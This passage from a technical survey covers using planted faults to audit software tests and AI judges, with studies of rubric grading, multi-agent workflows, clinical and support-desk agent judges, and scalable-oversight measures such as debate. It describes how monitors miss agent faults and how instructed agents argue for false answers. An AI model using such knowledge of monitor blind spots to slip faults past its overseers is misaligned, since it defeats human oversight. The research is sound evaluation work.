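where F₁ is the set of tests that fail on the real fault and F₂ is the set that fail on the mutant. The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests fail. If two tests fail on the real fault and only one of them fails on the mutant, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

How much a mutant's code looked like the real fault was almost useless for predicting how similarly it behaved. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was below 0.1. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.42 for the mutants that looked most like the real fault, 0.40 for those that looked least like it, and 0.41 for random ones. In one example, a programmer had left out a check for a missing value. A classical operator that makes the check always succeed produces code that looks quite different from the fault but behaves identically. For 417 of the 592 faults, at least one of the four tools produced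 a mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the fault.

Ojdanic and colleagues could compare behaviour only on the existing tests, so two faults with a coefficient of 1 might still differ on other inputs. But their result suggests that a fault planted in an AI answer may not be as hard to detect as a typical model error, even if it reads like one.

### Planting defects in written answers

Mutation operators for code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", are no use for recipes or essays. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived operators for such work from 1,000 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer. A language model listed the defects in each worse answer, then sorted them by the change that would produce them, such as leaving something out or inventing a fact, and by the quality they damage, such as completeness or factual accuracy. Each of the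 resulting 201 operators includes a condition for when it applies and instructions for a language model to introduce the defect.

Mubric uses the operators to improve rubrics:

1. A language model writes a rubric for a new task, and another writes a reference answer.
2. A model picks suitable operators and applies each one separately to the reference answer.
3. A model checks that each planted defect is present and makes the answer worse.
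4. An AI judge scores the reference answer and the mutants with the rubric. A mutant survives if its total is less than 8 points out of 100 below the reference answer's and it loses less than 2 points out of 4 on every single criterion. The judge scores survivors three more times, and a majority decides.
5. A model revises the rubric in response to the survivors, and Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalises those mutants more.

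One task was to write a recipe for tahini, a sesame paste. The mutant included the false claim that toasting the seeds removes their natural oils and so prevents bitterness. The original rubric covered the ingredients and the steps, and both the mutant and the reference answer scored 100. After Mubric added a criterion on factual accuracy, the mutant scored 87.5 and the reference answer still scored 100.

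Another task was to work out how many words people speak each day. The mutant multiplied 130 words a minute by 60 minutes and got 78,000 instead of 7,800. The rubric already required correct arithmetic, but the judge gave the mutant full marks every time. Its score fell to 82.35 only after the revised criterion explicitly required intermediate calculations to be correct.

Yang and colleagues then tested the rubrics on 703 new tasks, each again with a better and a worse answer, and counted how often the better answer scored higher. Across two AI judges, this happened 57.27% of the time with Mubric, 7.48 percentage points more than with MRRG, the best of six rival methods. Mubric came first in eight of the ten combinations of judge and dataset, and its lead was statistically significant in seven of them.

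To find out what made the difference, they removed parts of the method. They did this only with the cheaper judge, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

| Version of Mubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 51.78% |
| First rubric, without revision | 47.94% |
| Revision without mutants | 45.38% |
| Operators invented for each task | 44.24% |

Simply asking a model to improve the rubric made it worse, and so did using operators that a model had invented. Operators based on real defects helped, but only by 3.84 points. With this judge, the first rubric was already about 2.5 points better than MRRG's, so the mutants don't account for the whole lead.

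Even after revision against planted defects, Mubric's rubrics picked the better answer only 57% of the time. Comparing this with the 50% expected from guessing is a little unfair, because some rivals scored below 35%, which suggests that ties counted as errors. The test sets were also deliberately hard, with subtle differences in quality and misleading presentation. The choice of judge mattered more than the mutants did, as accuracy was about 63% with GPT-5.4-mini and 52% with Gemini. Because Mubric retests a revised rubric on the same mutants that prompted the revision, success there is weak evidence that the rubric will catch other defects.

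### Planting faults in a team of agents

When several AI agents work together, a fault may lie in how they are connected. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) plant faults in these connections. One of their examples is a customer service system in which a first agent passes each request to one of two specialists. One answers common questions, and the other books seats. The specialist that answers questions may look up answers, but a restriction forbids it from changing a booking.

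They defined fourteen operators in four families. The table also gives the share of mutants that each of two kinds of test suite killed. One imitates a developer's quick checks of the agents nearest the entry point, and the other imitates a benchmark that checks whether the system completes its tasks.

| Family | What the operators do | Quick checks | Task benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handover between agents | 66.5% | 52.7% |
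| Tools | Remove, redirect, break or rename a tool | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| Restrictions | Turn a ban into a permission, turn a permission into a ban, or delete a ban | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or delete instructions | 61.5% | 59.0% |

The experiment used ten workflows, 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs. Because the agents don't behave the same way every time, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times. For the scores in the table, a test counted as killing a mutant if at least two of the three runs differed from the original in the tools used, the handovers or the blocked calls.

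The 177 mutants that let an agent make a forbidden call were even harder to catch. The quick checks caught 55.9% of them and the task benchmark caught 50.3%. An agent that gains a permission can still finish its task, and a test that checks only for success will then pass. The two suites roughly imitate current practice, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

A third suite, which tested every connection and every restriction, killed 100% of the mutants by every measure. It did so by definition, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant only if some test of the connections it affected could detect it. This rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants from the scores in the table. Some of those may have been harmless, but others may have been real faults that the third suite missed.

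Mutants made by deleting a ban on a tool were the hardest to detect. The two suites and a random one caught only 19% to 28% of them. But these mutants may not be faults, because the tool was still missing from the agent's list of permitted tools, so the agent couldn't use it anyway. Whether they count as faults depends on whether the ban was supposed to matter as a second safeguard.

### Equivalent, duplicate and invalid mutants

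An auditor who keeps bad mutants gets a misleading score. Suppose a test suite is run on 100 mutants, of which 20 are equivalent to the original program, and kills 72 of the other 80. Its true score is 90%, but it appears to be 72% if nobody removes the equivalent mutants.

Equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike, although many individual cases are easy. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. The paper on SMART treats the share as negligible and leaves equivalent mutants in the score. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on when one counts, because equivalent mutants always survive a sound test suite and so make up a growing share of the surviving mutants as tests kill the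 others.

Duplicate mutants distort the score in either direction. The test min(1, 2) = 1 killed two of three mutants of min. Adding two more copies of "always return a", which that test misses, would have lowered the score from 67% to 40%. Adding two more copies of "always return b", which it kills, would have raised the score to 80%.

Some mutants are redundant even though they aren't copies. In min, every test that kills "always return a" or "always return b" also kills the mutant with "greater than". Researchers call such a mutant subsumed. The test min(1, 2) = 1 kills two out of three mutants if the subsumed one is counted, and one out of two if it isn't. Papadakis and colleagues warn that subsumed mutants inflate scores and make them hard to interpret.

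Invalid mutants, such as programs that don't compile, inflate the score if a tool counts their failure as a detection. About 90% of SMART's mutants compiled. When the judge is an AI, an auditor should also remove anything that reveals the fault. Some systems ask the model to label the changed code as a mutant, and a judge that saw the label could reject the work without finding the fault.

Automatic filters remove some of the equivalent mutants. One method compiles the original program and the mutant and compares the machine code. If the two are identical, the mutant is certainly equivalent, but many equivalent mutants compile to different code. Shu and colleagues compared this method with language models on 3,302 Java mutants. A small classifier they trained on top of the code model CodeT5+ reached an average precision of 96% and an average recall of 76% over the two classes, equivalent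 and not equivalent. These averages imply that the classifier found only about half of the equivalent mutants but almost never discarded one that was not equivalent. The training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar code.

### People, votes and Meta's equivalence check

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of vetting in industry. Its system, ACH, starts from a description of a concern, in this case privacy. Given a program and its existing tests, a language model plants faults relevant to that concern. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether each mutant would always behave like the original, and prompts it again to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

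ACH generated 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes. Of the mutants, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, but a quarter of those were exact copies of the original code. After the equivalence check, 4,660 remained, from which ACH produced 571 new tests. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

To test the equivalence check, Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. When they counted "unsure" as "equivalent", 79% of the mutants the check discarded were equivalent (its precision), but it discarded only 47% of the equivalent mutants (its recall).

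Many of the failures involved mutants in which the model had only added a comment, such as a note about a bug that wasn't there. There were 93 of these among the 381 mutants, and the checker tended to treat them as real changes to the program. Removing added comments and discarding exact copies raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues say these scores don't make the model an excellent judge of equivalence, because most of its mutants either obviously changed the program or obviously didn't.

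An auditor will care more about how many equivalent mutants remain. Before the clean-up, 72 of the 277 mutants that the checker kept (26%) were equivalent. Afterwards, 8 of 259 (3%) were. Even 3% can matter, because if a verifier kills 95% of the 251 real mutants, about 13 real mutants survive along with the 8 equivalent ones, and more than a third of the apparent misses are false.

ACH can tolerate this because its engineers review tests rather than mutants. An equivalent mutant never leads to a test that distinguishes it from the original, so it wastes only computing time. In an audit, the surviving mutants are the findings, so people should inspect them before blaming the verifier. A mutant killed by a reliable test suite needs less attention because the failed test shows that it behaves differently. An AI judge's rejection doesn't show this, since the judge may reject an equivalent mutant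 by mistake.

Human review was easy at Meta, where only 10 of the 381 mutants required noticeable thought. The mistakes people made with Daikon's rules suggest that review won't always be this easy.

A vote by several models is cheaper than human review. ACH used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, and Foster and colleagues expected better results from combining several. The gain may be small if the models make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges did, so their votes were worth only about two independent ones.

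Voting can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose an auditor plants 100 real faults, and the models that vet them discard 10 because they don't recognise them as faults. An AI judge with the same blind spots misses those 10 and five others. It catches 85 of the 100 faults, but its reported score is 85 of 90, or 94%. The auditor would do better to send disputed mutants to a person than to discard them.

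### Who decides that the change is a fault

Vetting brings back the oracle problem. The best evidence that a code mutant isn't equivalent to the original is an input on which the two give different results. Engels and colleagues required such an input for every backdoor, and each successful ACH test supplies one. But to call that difference a fault, someone still has to know that the original is right on that input and that the specification rules out the mutant's behaviour. Sion and April's specification, for example, left open whether an empty payment key was valid.

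Any edit to a written answer changes the text, but no single input can show whether the edit makes the answer worse. Mubric uses a language model to judge this, so its mutants are only as reliable as that model's judgements.

Starting from a correct original makes the judgement much easier, because the reviewer knows where the change is and can compare the two versions side by side. For example, a reviewer can see that 130 times 60 is 7,800, not 78,000, without having to estimate how many words humanity speaks in a day. This is the main attraction for scalable oversight, since people may be able to recognise one planted error in work they couldn't have produced or fully checked themselves.

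The advantage depends on the original answer being correct. Mubric's reference answers come from a language model, and Yang and colleagues describe no separate check that those answers are correct. If an answer already contains a serious error, the judge may give both versions low scores, which would hide the effect of the planted error. An edit might also correct an existing mistake by accident.

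Vetting could go on forever, with one model vetting the mutants, another vetting the first model, and people vetting both. But an auditor can stop at a sample that people can label reliably, as Foster and colleagues did with their 381 mutants, and use it to measure the error rate of whatever vets the rest. If people can't label even a sample, the auditor has to use faults that some other oracle can confirm, such as a broken step in a formal proof that the proof checker rejects, though these may not be the faults that matter most.

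## Scoring a verifier against its mutants

Once the mutants have passed vetting, the auditor can score the verifier against them. If the verifier kills K of the M mutants, and E of the M are equivalent to the original, its mutation score is

K / (M − E).

The formula has no term for false alarms. Software engineers don't need one because they run the tests on the original program before they mutate it, and they repair or remove any test that fails. Every remaining test passes on the original, so if a reliable test fails on a mutant, the planted fault must be the cause.

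An AI judge isn't guaranteed to accept the clean parent, and if it rejects the parent, nobody can simply delete the part of the judge responsible. A judge that rejects everything kills every mutant and gets a mutation score of 100%.

### Comparing each mutant with its clean parent

To correct for this, the auditor gives the judge both the mutant and its clean parent, separately, and counts how often it flags each as faulty. Every pair then has one of four outcomes. Let b₁₁ be the number of pairs in which the judge flags both versions, b₁₀ the number in which it flags only the mutant, b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean parent, and b₀₀ the number in which it flags neither. With n pairs in total, paired discrimination is

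Δ = (b₁₁ + b₁₀)/n − (b₁₁ + b₀₁)/n = (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n.

Pairs in which the judge flags both versions cancel out, so a judge that flags everything scores 0. A judge that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags at random scores about 0. A perfect judge scores 1.

The clean parents must be correct, or the judge will lose points for noticing a real fault. It also helps to check that the judge isn't reacting to just any edit. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) includes 60 control runs with harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a reported number.

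A judge can also flag a mutant for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) counts a catch only if the judge identifies the planted fault, a superseded clause, but counts any finding against the matching correct answer as a false alarm. This makes it harder for a judge to score well by raising vague objections.

### Five judges at a simulated support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used paired discrimination to test judges of AI agents. At a simulated support desk, a fixed script handles each refund request correctly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. To make a mutant, a program changes one step and reruns the case, so the simulated desk still generates the responses to the agent's actions. The desk will pay a refund even if nobody has checked eligibility, because otherwise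 some faults would only cause an error.

The test set had 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 mutants of each of six fault types. Four of the five judges used language models that are small by current standards, with 14 billion (14B) or 8 billion (8B) parameters. The fifth was a program that checked eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Mutants flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
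| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three verdicts from that model | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B judge has the highest mutation score of the five, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its verdicts are useless. Its output still held some information about the faults, because in 222 of the 297 mutants it flagged, it also named the step that contained the planted fault.

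The results for individual fault types show that a mutation score can mislead even when a judge doesn't flag everything. The next table compares the 14B judge that saw only the reply with the one that checked each step.

| Planted fault | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: Δ | Each step: flagged | Each step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
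| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing the task | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four faults left the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge could not tell a mutant from its clean parent. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these mutants, depending on the type of fault. The rates differed because the faults occurred in different cases. The two payment faults could occur only in cases where a refund was due, and the judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs of that kind. The other two faults also occurred in cases such as expired refund windows, where the judge flagged no clean runs.

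This is also why the auditor should compare each mutant with its own parent. Overall, the reply-only judge flagged 61% of mutants and 33% of clean runs, a difference of 28 percentage points. Mohammadi calculated paired discrimination from the 251 mutants whose parents were among the 100 clean runs, and it was only 16 points. It is lower because many of the mutants came from cases the judge tended to flag even without the mutation.

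Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test in October with the same model and prompt but ran the model on newer software. The judge now flagged only 20% to 26% of the mutants in the first four rows, but its paired discrimination on them was still zero. Someone tracking only the share of mutants flagged would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, when it could not detect them in either test.

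These percentages come from one artificial setting and may not apply to faults agents make on their own. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, the rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 as faulty, all of them early stops. The October version of the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

### When the worst judge misses the fewest dangerous errors

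Ghafouri applied the same method to AI agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in 193 correct runs, including wrong patients, tenfold dose errors and skipped laboratory checks. Six AI judges then reviewed the runs with different amounts of information. The table gives their combined results when they were asked to make an overall assessment.

| What the judges saw | Most dangerous errors missed | Correct runs flagged | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed |
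|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 11% | 56% | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Also the agent's actions | 0% | 44% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Also the records returned and the agent's reasoning | 8% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

A hospital that looked only at missed dangerous errors would choose the judges in the second row. That might be the right choice if a doctor could quickly review everything these judges flagged, but they also flagged 44% of the correct runs and could barely recognise errors that changed the final answer. The judges in the first row are more worrying because they caught 89% of the most dangerous errors while having no measurable ability to distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

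The figures for dangerous errors come from only 12 mutants, each seen by six judges. The study used fixed rules to rate which errors were the most dangerous, and no clinician reviewed those ratings.

### Base rates and small samples

Some familiar measures do penalise false alarms but still depend on how many faults the auditor puts in the test set. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are faulty. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of faults that the verifier flags:

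F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test set were faulty, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and a seemingly good F1 of 0.86.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) shows how this can reverse a ranking. A set of automatic tests flagged 47.7% of the mutants and none of the correct models, while an AI judge flagged 87.1% of the mutants and 53.3% of the correct models. The judge scored higher on F1, by 0.82 to 0.65, but the tests scored higher on recall minus the false alarm rate (the Youden index), by 0.48 to 0.34. A stronger AI judge beat both, flagging 91.7% of the mutants and 20% of the correct models, for a Youden index of 0.72.

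Precision still matters when people have to act on the verdicts, but it should reflect the fault rate they expect in practice. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs are faulty. In 1,000 runs, Mohammadi's step-checking judge would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty ones. If it raised no false alarms on the 950 correct runs, its precision would be 1.00.

But finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing none is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. At f = 3.6%, this probability is still 2.5%, so a 95% confidence interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, extends from zero to 3.6%. At the upper limit, the judge would also flag about 34 of the 950 correct runs, and its precision would fall to 43/77, or about 0.56.

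By the same formula, about 3,700 clean runs without a false alarm would lower the interval's upper limit to 0.1%. Collecting many clean runs is therefore worthwhile, especially when real faults are rare.

The pairs also allow a test of whether a small score could be luck. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged only the mutant in 10 pairs and only the clean parent in 2. If the planted promise had made no difference, each of these 12 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then occur about 3.9% of the time, so the judge probably detected some of the promises.

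Calculations like this treat the mutants as independent, which they often aren't. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught the one offering a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 total attempts. Testing the same sentences another thousand times would make the estimate more precise only for those four sentences. Ghafouri allowed for a related problem by grouping runs from the same task when calculating confidence intervals.

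### How redundant mutants inflate the score

Even a precise score can be misleading if many of the mutants are redundant, as the subsumed mutant of min was. Real programs have far more redundant mutants than min does.

Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, worked out which replacements are redundant for each kind of comparison and logical connector, and removed the redundant mutants from ten Java programs. Each program had one test suite written by developers and one generated automatically. All 20 suites scored lower after the removal. Overall, the score fell from 0.679 to 0.644 for the developers' suites and from 0.547 to 0.485 for the generated ones. The largest drop was from 0.643 to 0.461.

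In *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016) looked for all the redundancies in seven small C programs, not just those that follow from the meaning of the operators. They recorded which of 512 tests killed which mutants, then kept only dominator mutants, which no other mutant makes redundant. They counted mutants killed by exactly the same tests as one. The programs averaged about 4,850 mutants each, but only about 41 dominators. Tests that killed every mutant made by a standard set of operators scored above 0.90 on the full collection, but between 0.63 and 0.79 on the dominators.

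An auditor of an AI judge can inflate the judge's score in much the same way, by planting many faults that are easy to notice. The step-checking judge scored 86% overall, catching nearly all the faults of five types but only 18% of the 50 invented promises. At the same detection rates, it would have scored 96% if there had been 10 invented promises and 59% if there had been 250.

Paired discrimination doesn't solve this, since it is also an average over whatever mutants the auditor chose. The safest remedy is to report each fault type separately. An overall score is meaningful only if the auditor can justify the mix of faults, for example by how often each type occurs in real work or how much harm it does.

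### Estimating how many faults remain

A related method, error seeding, uses planted faults to estimate how many natural ones a tester has missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills.

Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults in a program. A tester who doesn't know about them finds 15, along with 30 natural faults. The tester has found 75% of the planted faults. If natural faults are equally easy to find, the 30 are also 75% of the total, so the program originally had

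30 / (15/20) = 40

natural faults, of which 10 remain.

The estimate depends on the assumption that natural and seeded faults are equally hard to find. If the natural faults were harder and the tester found only half of them, there were 60, and 30 remain. The estimate would then be too low by 20 faults, and it would most undercount the kinds of faults that the tester is worst at finding. The Air Force report also notes that if some faults are inherently harder to find, the method in effect counts only the easier ones.

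The report also describes a version that needs no planted faults. Two people search the same program independently. If the first finds t faults, the second finds s, and they have c in common, the estimated total is st/c. For example, if they find 20 and 25 faults and have 5 in common, the estimate is 100. With 6 in common it drops to 83, and with 4 it rises to 125, so one shared fault more or less can change the estimate substantially.

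Two AI judges would cost less than two people, but they often share blind spots. They would tend to find the same faults, which makes c too large and the estimate too low.

Mills's method also assumes that every natural fault the tester reports is real. With an AI judge, an auditor has to allow for false alarms. Suppose a share e of all runs is faulty, and the judge flags a share s of faulty runs and a share f of correct ones. The share it flags overall is q = es + (1 − e)f, and solving for e gives

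e = (q − f) / (s − f).

The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes faulty runs from correct ones. If it is zero, the number of faults can't be estimated from the number of flags. Even if it is high, small errors in the false alarm rate f can distort the estimate when faults are rare. Suppose Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 10% of an agent's runs. The estimated fault rate would be 11.7% with no false alarms, but 7.8% with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. Both estimates assume that natural faults are as easy to catch as planted ones.

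### Does the judge reward honesty?

Researchers who compare methods of scalable oversight have often measured how accurate the judge is after hearing from a more capable model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure. Its counterexample is OpenTrust, a method in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge. OpenTrust could therefore score higher on this measure than methods that involve real scrutiny, although it amounts to no oversight at all.

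They propose the agent score difference instead. For each question, an agent argues for the true answer in one trial and for the false answer in another. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first trial, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. Then

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂.

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This judge favours whichever answer the agent defends, so it would be right 50% of the time if half the agents were honest and 90% of the time if nine in ten were. Its agent score difference would be 0.29 in both cases. OpenTrust believes both agents with probability 1, so it scores log 1 − log 1 = 0.

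Like paired discrimination, the agent score difference compares how a judge responds to a good and a bad version of the same thing. But it uses the judge's degree of belief, so it can reflect a change in confidence that doesn't alter the verdict. Also, the agent defending the false answer tries to persuade the judge, whereas a mutant just contains a fault.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored highest. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single agent, scored lower than having the judge answer alone. The demonstration was small, and the agents argued for false answers only because the researchers told them to. A model that was deceptive for its own reasons might argue differently.

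### Deferring to the model under evaluation

OpenTrust is artificial, but people may do something similar. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model answered questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, people were more likely to be right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and they did best when they exchanged none. The paper suggests that part of the benefit came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone detecting any errors in the model's reasoning.

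They also ran two experiments. In the first, a model working alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw arguments for both answers, 73%. In the second, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching answers from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. One group was right 74% of the time, and another that also received research suggestions from the model, 73%. After their research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

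Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with deference to the model. They tested only simple methods on questions with two possible answers, so their results don't show that better methods would fail. They also suggest a second baseline, open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it chooses and the judge then decides. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

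Simple deference is hard to beat because even a judge with positive discrimination can do worse. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions with 75% accuracy, and the judge picks the other answer whenever it rejects the model's. If the judge rejects 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, its discrimination is the difference, 0.25. Out of 100 questions, it corrects 10 of the model's 25 mistakes but overturns about 11 of its 75 correct answers, so the judge's accuracy is about 74%.

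In general, the judge improves on deference only if es > (1 − e)f, where e is now the share of the model's answers that are wrong. When the model is right 75% of the time, the judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it rejects right ones. When the model is right 95% of the time, that ratio must exceed 19.

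## Finding out why a mutant survived

A mutation score shows how many faults a verifier missed, but not how to fix the verifier. Catching one surviving mutant may require adding a test input, while catching another may require adding an assertion or showing an AI judge more of the agent's work. The auditor therefore has to find where each fault's effect was lost.

### Four conditions for catching a fault

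A test catches a fault only if four conditions hold:

1. The test reaches the fault, meaning that it runs the faulty code.
2. The fault infects the program's state, so that some stored or returned value is wrong.
3. The infection propagates to something the test can observe, such as the program's output.
4. The oracle examines the part that is wrong and rejects it.

Lecture slides from George Mason University call these conditions reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. Mutation tools don't always check all of them. Papadakis and colleagues explain that a test weakly kills a mutant if the mutant's state differs from the original program's right after the changed code runs, and strongly kills it if their outputs differ. A weakly killed mutant can still produce the same output as the original, because later steps may hide the difference.

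*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives a small example of a test that misses a fault in code it runs. A program stores a number, which starts at 0. The method add(x) adds x to the number, and isEven() returns true if the number is even. The test calls add(6) and asserts that isEven() returns true, giving 100% coverage. A mutant is made by deleting the body of add so that it does nothing. The stored number is now 0 instead of 6, but both are even, so the test still passes.

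The same mutant can survive other tests for other reasons:

| Test | Stored number: original, mutant | isEven(): original, mutant | Outcome for the mutant | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert that isEven() is true, without calling add | 0, 0 | true, true | Survives: not reached | Call add |
| Call add(0), assert that isEven() is true | 0, 0 | true, true | Survives: no infection | Add a number other than 0 |
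| Call add(6), assert that isEven() is true | 6, 0 | true, true | Survives: no propagation | Add an odd number, or check the stored number |
| Call add(5) and isEven(), assert nothing | 5, 0 | false, true | Survives: oracle doesn't examine the result | Assert that isEven() is false |
| Call add(5), assert that isEven() is false | 5, 0 | false, true | Killed | None |

Coverage would reveal only the problem in the first row. In the second, no assertion could help, because the original and the mutant are in the same state. In the third, the tester can change either the input or what the oracle observes. Staats and colleagues point out that these two repairs can partly substitute for each other. Longer tests give an error more time to reach the output, so checking the program's internal state becomes less useful.

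### Code that tests run but don't check

Niedermayr and colleagues call a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails when its whole body is removed. If the method has to return a value, they replace its body with one that returns a fixed value, then try a different value in case the first happened to be correct. This requires at most two mutants per method, and few are equivalent because the change is so drastic.

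In a study of 14 Java projects, an average of 11% of the mutated methods were pseudo-tested in projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The average was 35% in projects with system tests, which run large parts of a program and often check only the end result, and one of these projects reached 71%. Benchmarks that check only whether an AI agent completed its task resemble system tests that check only the end result.

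Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 Java projects they studied. Of the 28,808 methods analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share in individual projects ranged from 1% to 46%. One of these methods was supposed to copy data to two output streams. Its test checked only that the two streams held the same data, so it still passed when the method did nothing and left both streams empty. The test was fixed by comparing each stream with the data it should contain.

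Ordinary mutants can fail to reveal this kind of gap. For one method in the same study, the tests killed all 69 small mutants because every one crashed the program. Yet the tests still passed when the whole method body was removed.

Some gaps in a test suite are not worth closing. The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and thought only 30 deserved more testing. The others included debugging messages, trivial code and rarely used features. An auditor of an AI judge should likewise decide which surviving mutants matter before asking anyone to fix the judge.

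Removing whole methods also overlooks smaller gaps. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, deleted single statements instead. Across 27 projects, they found 722 statements that the tests ran but still passed without. Of these, 48% were in methods that were not pseudo-tested. One test, for example, gave a decoder invalid data and checked that the resulting error was of the right type. But the check ran only if an error occurred, so the test also passed when the decoder raised no error.

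To find out why tests miss such large changes, *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's state with and without the method body for 312 undetected removals in 15 projects. The tests reached all of the methods involved.

| What went wrong | Removals | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No infection | 114 (37%) | A new input |
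| Infection didn't reach the test | 115 (37%) | A new test that calls the method more directly |
| Infection reached the test, but no assertion examined it | 83 (27%) | A new assertion |

Adding an assertion to an existing test could close only about a quarter of these gaps. The proportions varied widely between projects, and one project supplied 118 of the 312 cases, so they may not hold elsewhere, but the reasons are familiar. Many of the methods with no infection return true or false, and the tests had only tried cases with one of those answers. All 19 of the undetected removals in methods that check whether two objects are equal were of this kind. Errors also tended to disappear before reaching the test when many other method calls lay between it and the faulty method.

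Sometimes the program needs changing rather than the test. In one of their examples, a method checks whether either of two sets is empty, then finds the elements they share. The method's result is the same whatever the check returns, so the check may be unnecessary.

### Measuring what the assertions depend on

In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) look for unchecked code without planting faults. Their tool records a run of the tests, then works backwards from each assertion to find every statement that influenced the value it checks. Checked coverage is the share of statements that influence at least one assertion, excluding statements that never could.

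Schuler and Zeller use the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers and counts its calls. It has six relevant statements. A test that calls it once and checks the result executes five of them, so statement coverage is 83%. But the statement that updates the counter doesn't affect the result, so only four statements influence the assertion and checked coverage is 67%.

The difference can be much larger in real programs. One test executed 83% of a parser's statements but never examined the parser's output, so checked coverage was zero. Adding an assertion that the output existed raised checked coverage to 65%, although that assertion would accept almost any output. Schuler and Zeller acknowledge this weakness and note that even asserting that an object equals itself would raise the score. High checked coverage therefore shows that many results affect some check, but not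 that the check is good.

Checked coverage was lower than statement coverage in all seven projects studied. In six of them the gap was between 17 and 34 percentage points. In the seventh it was 66 points, partly because the tool couldn't track how some of the data moved through the program.

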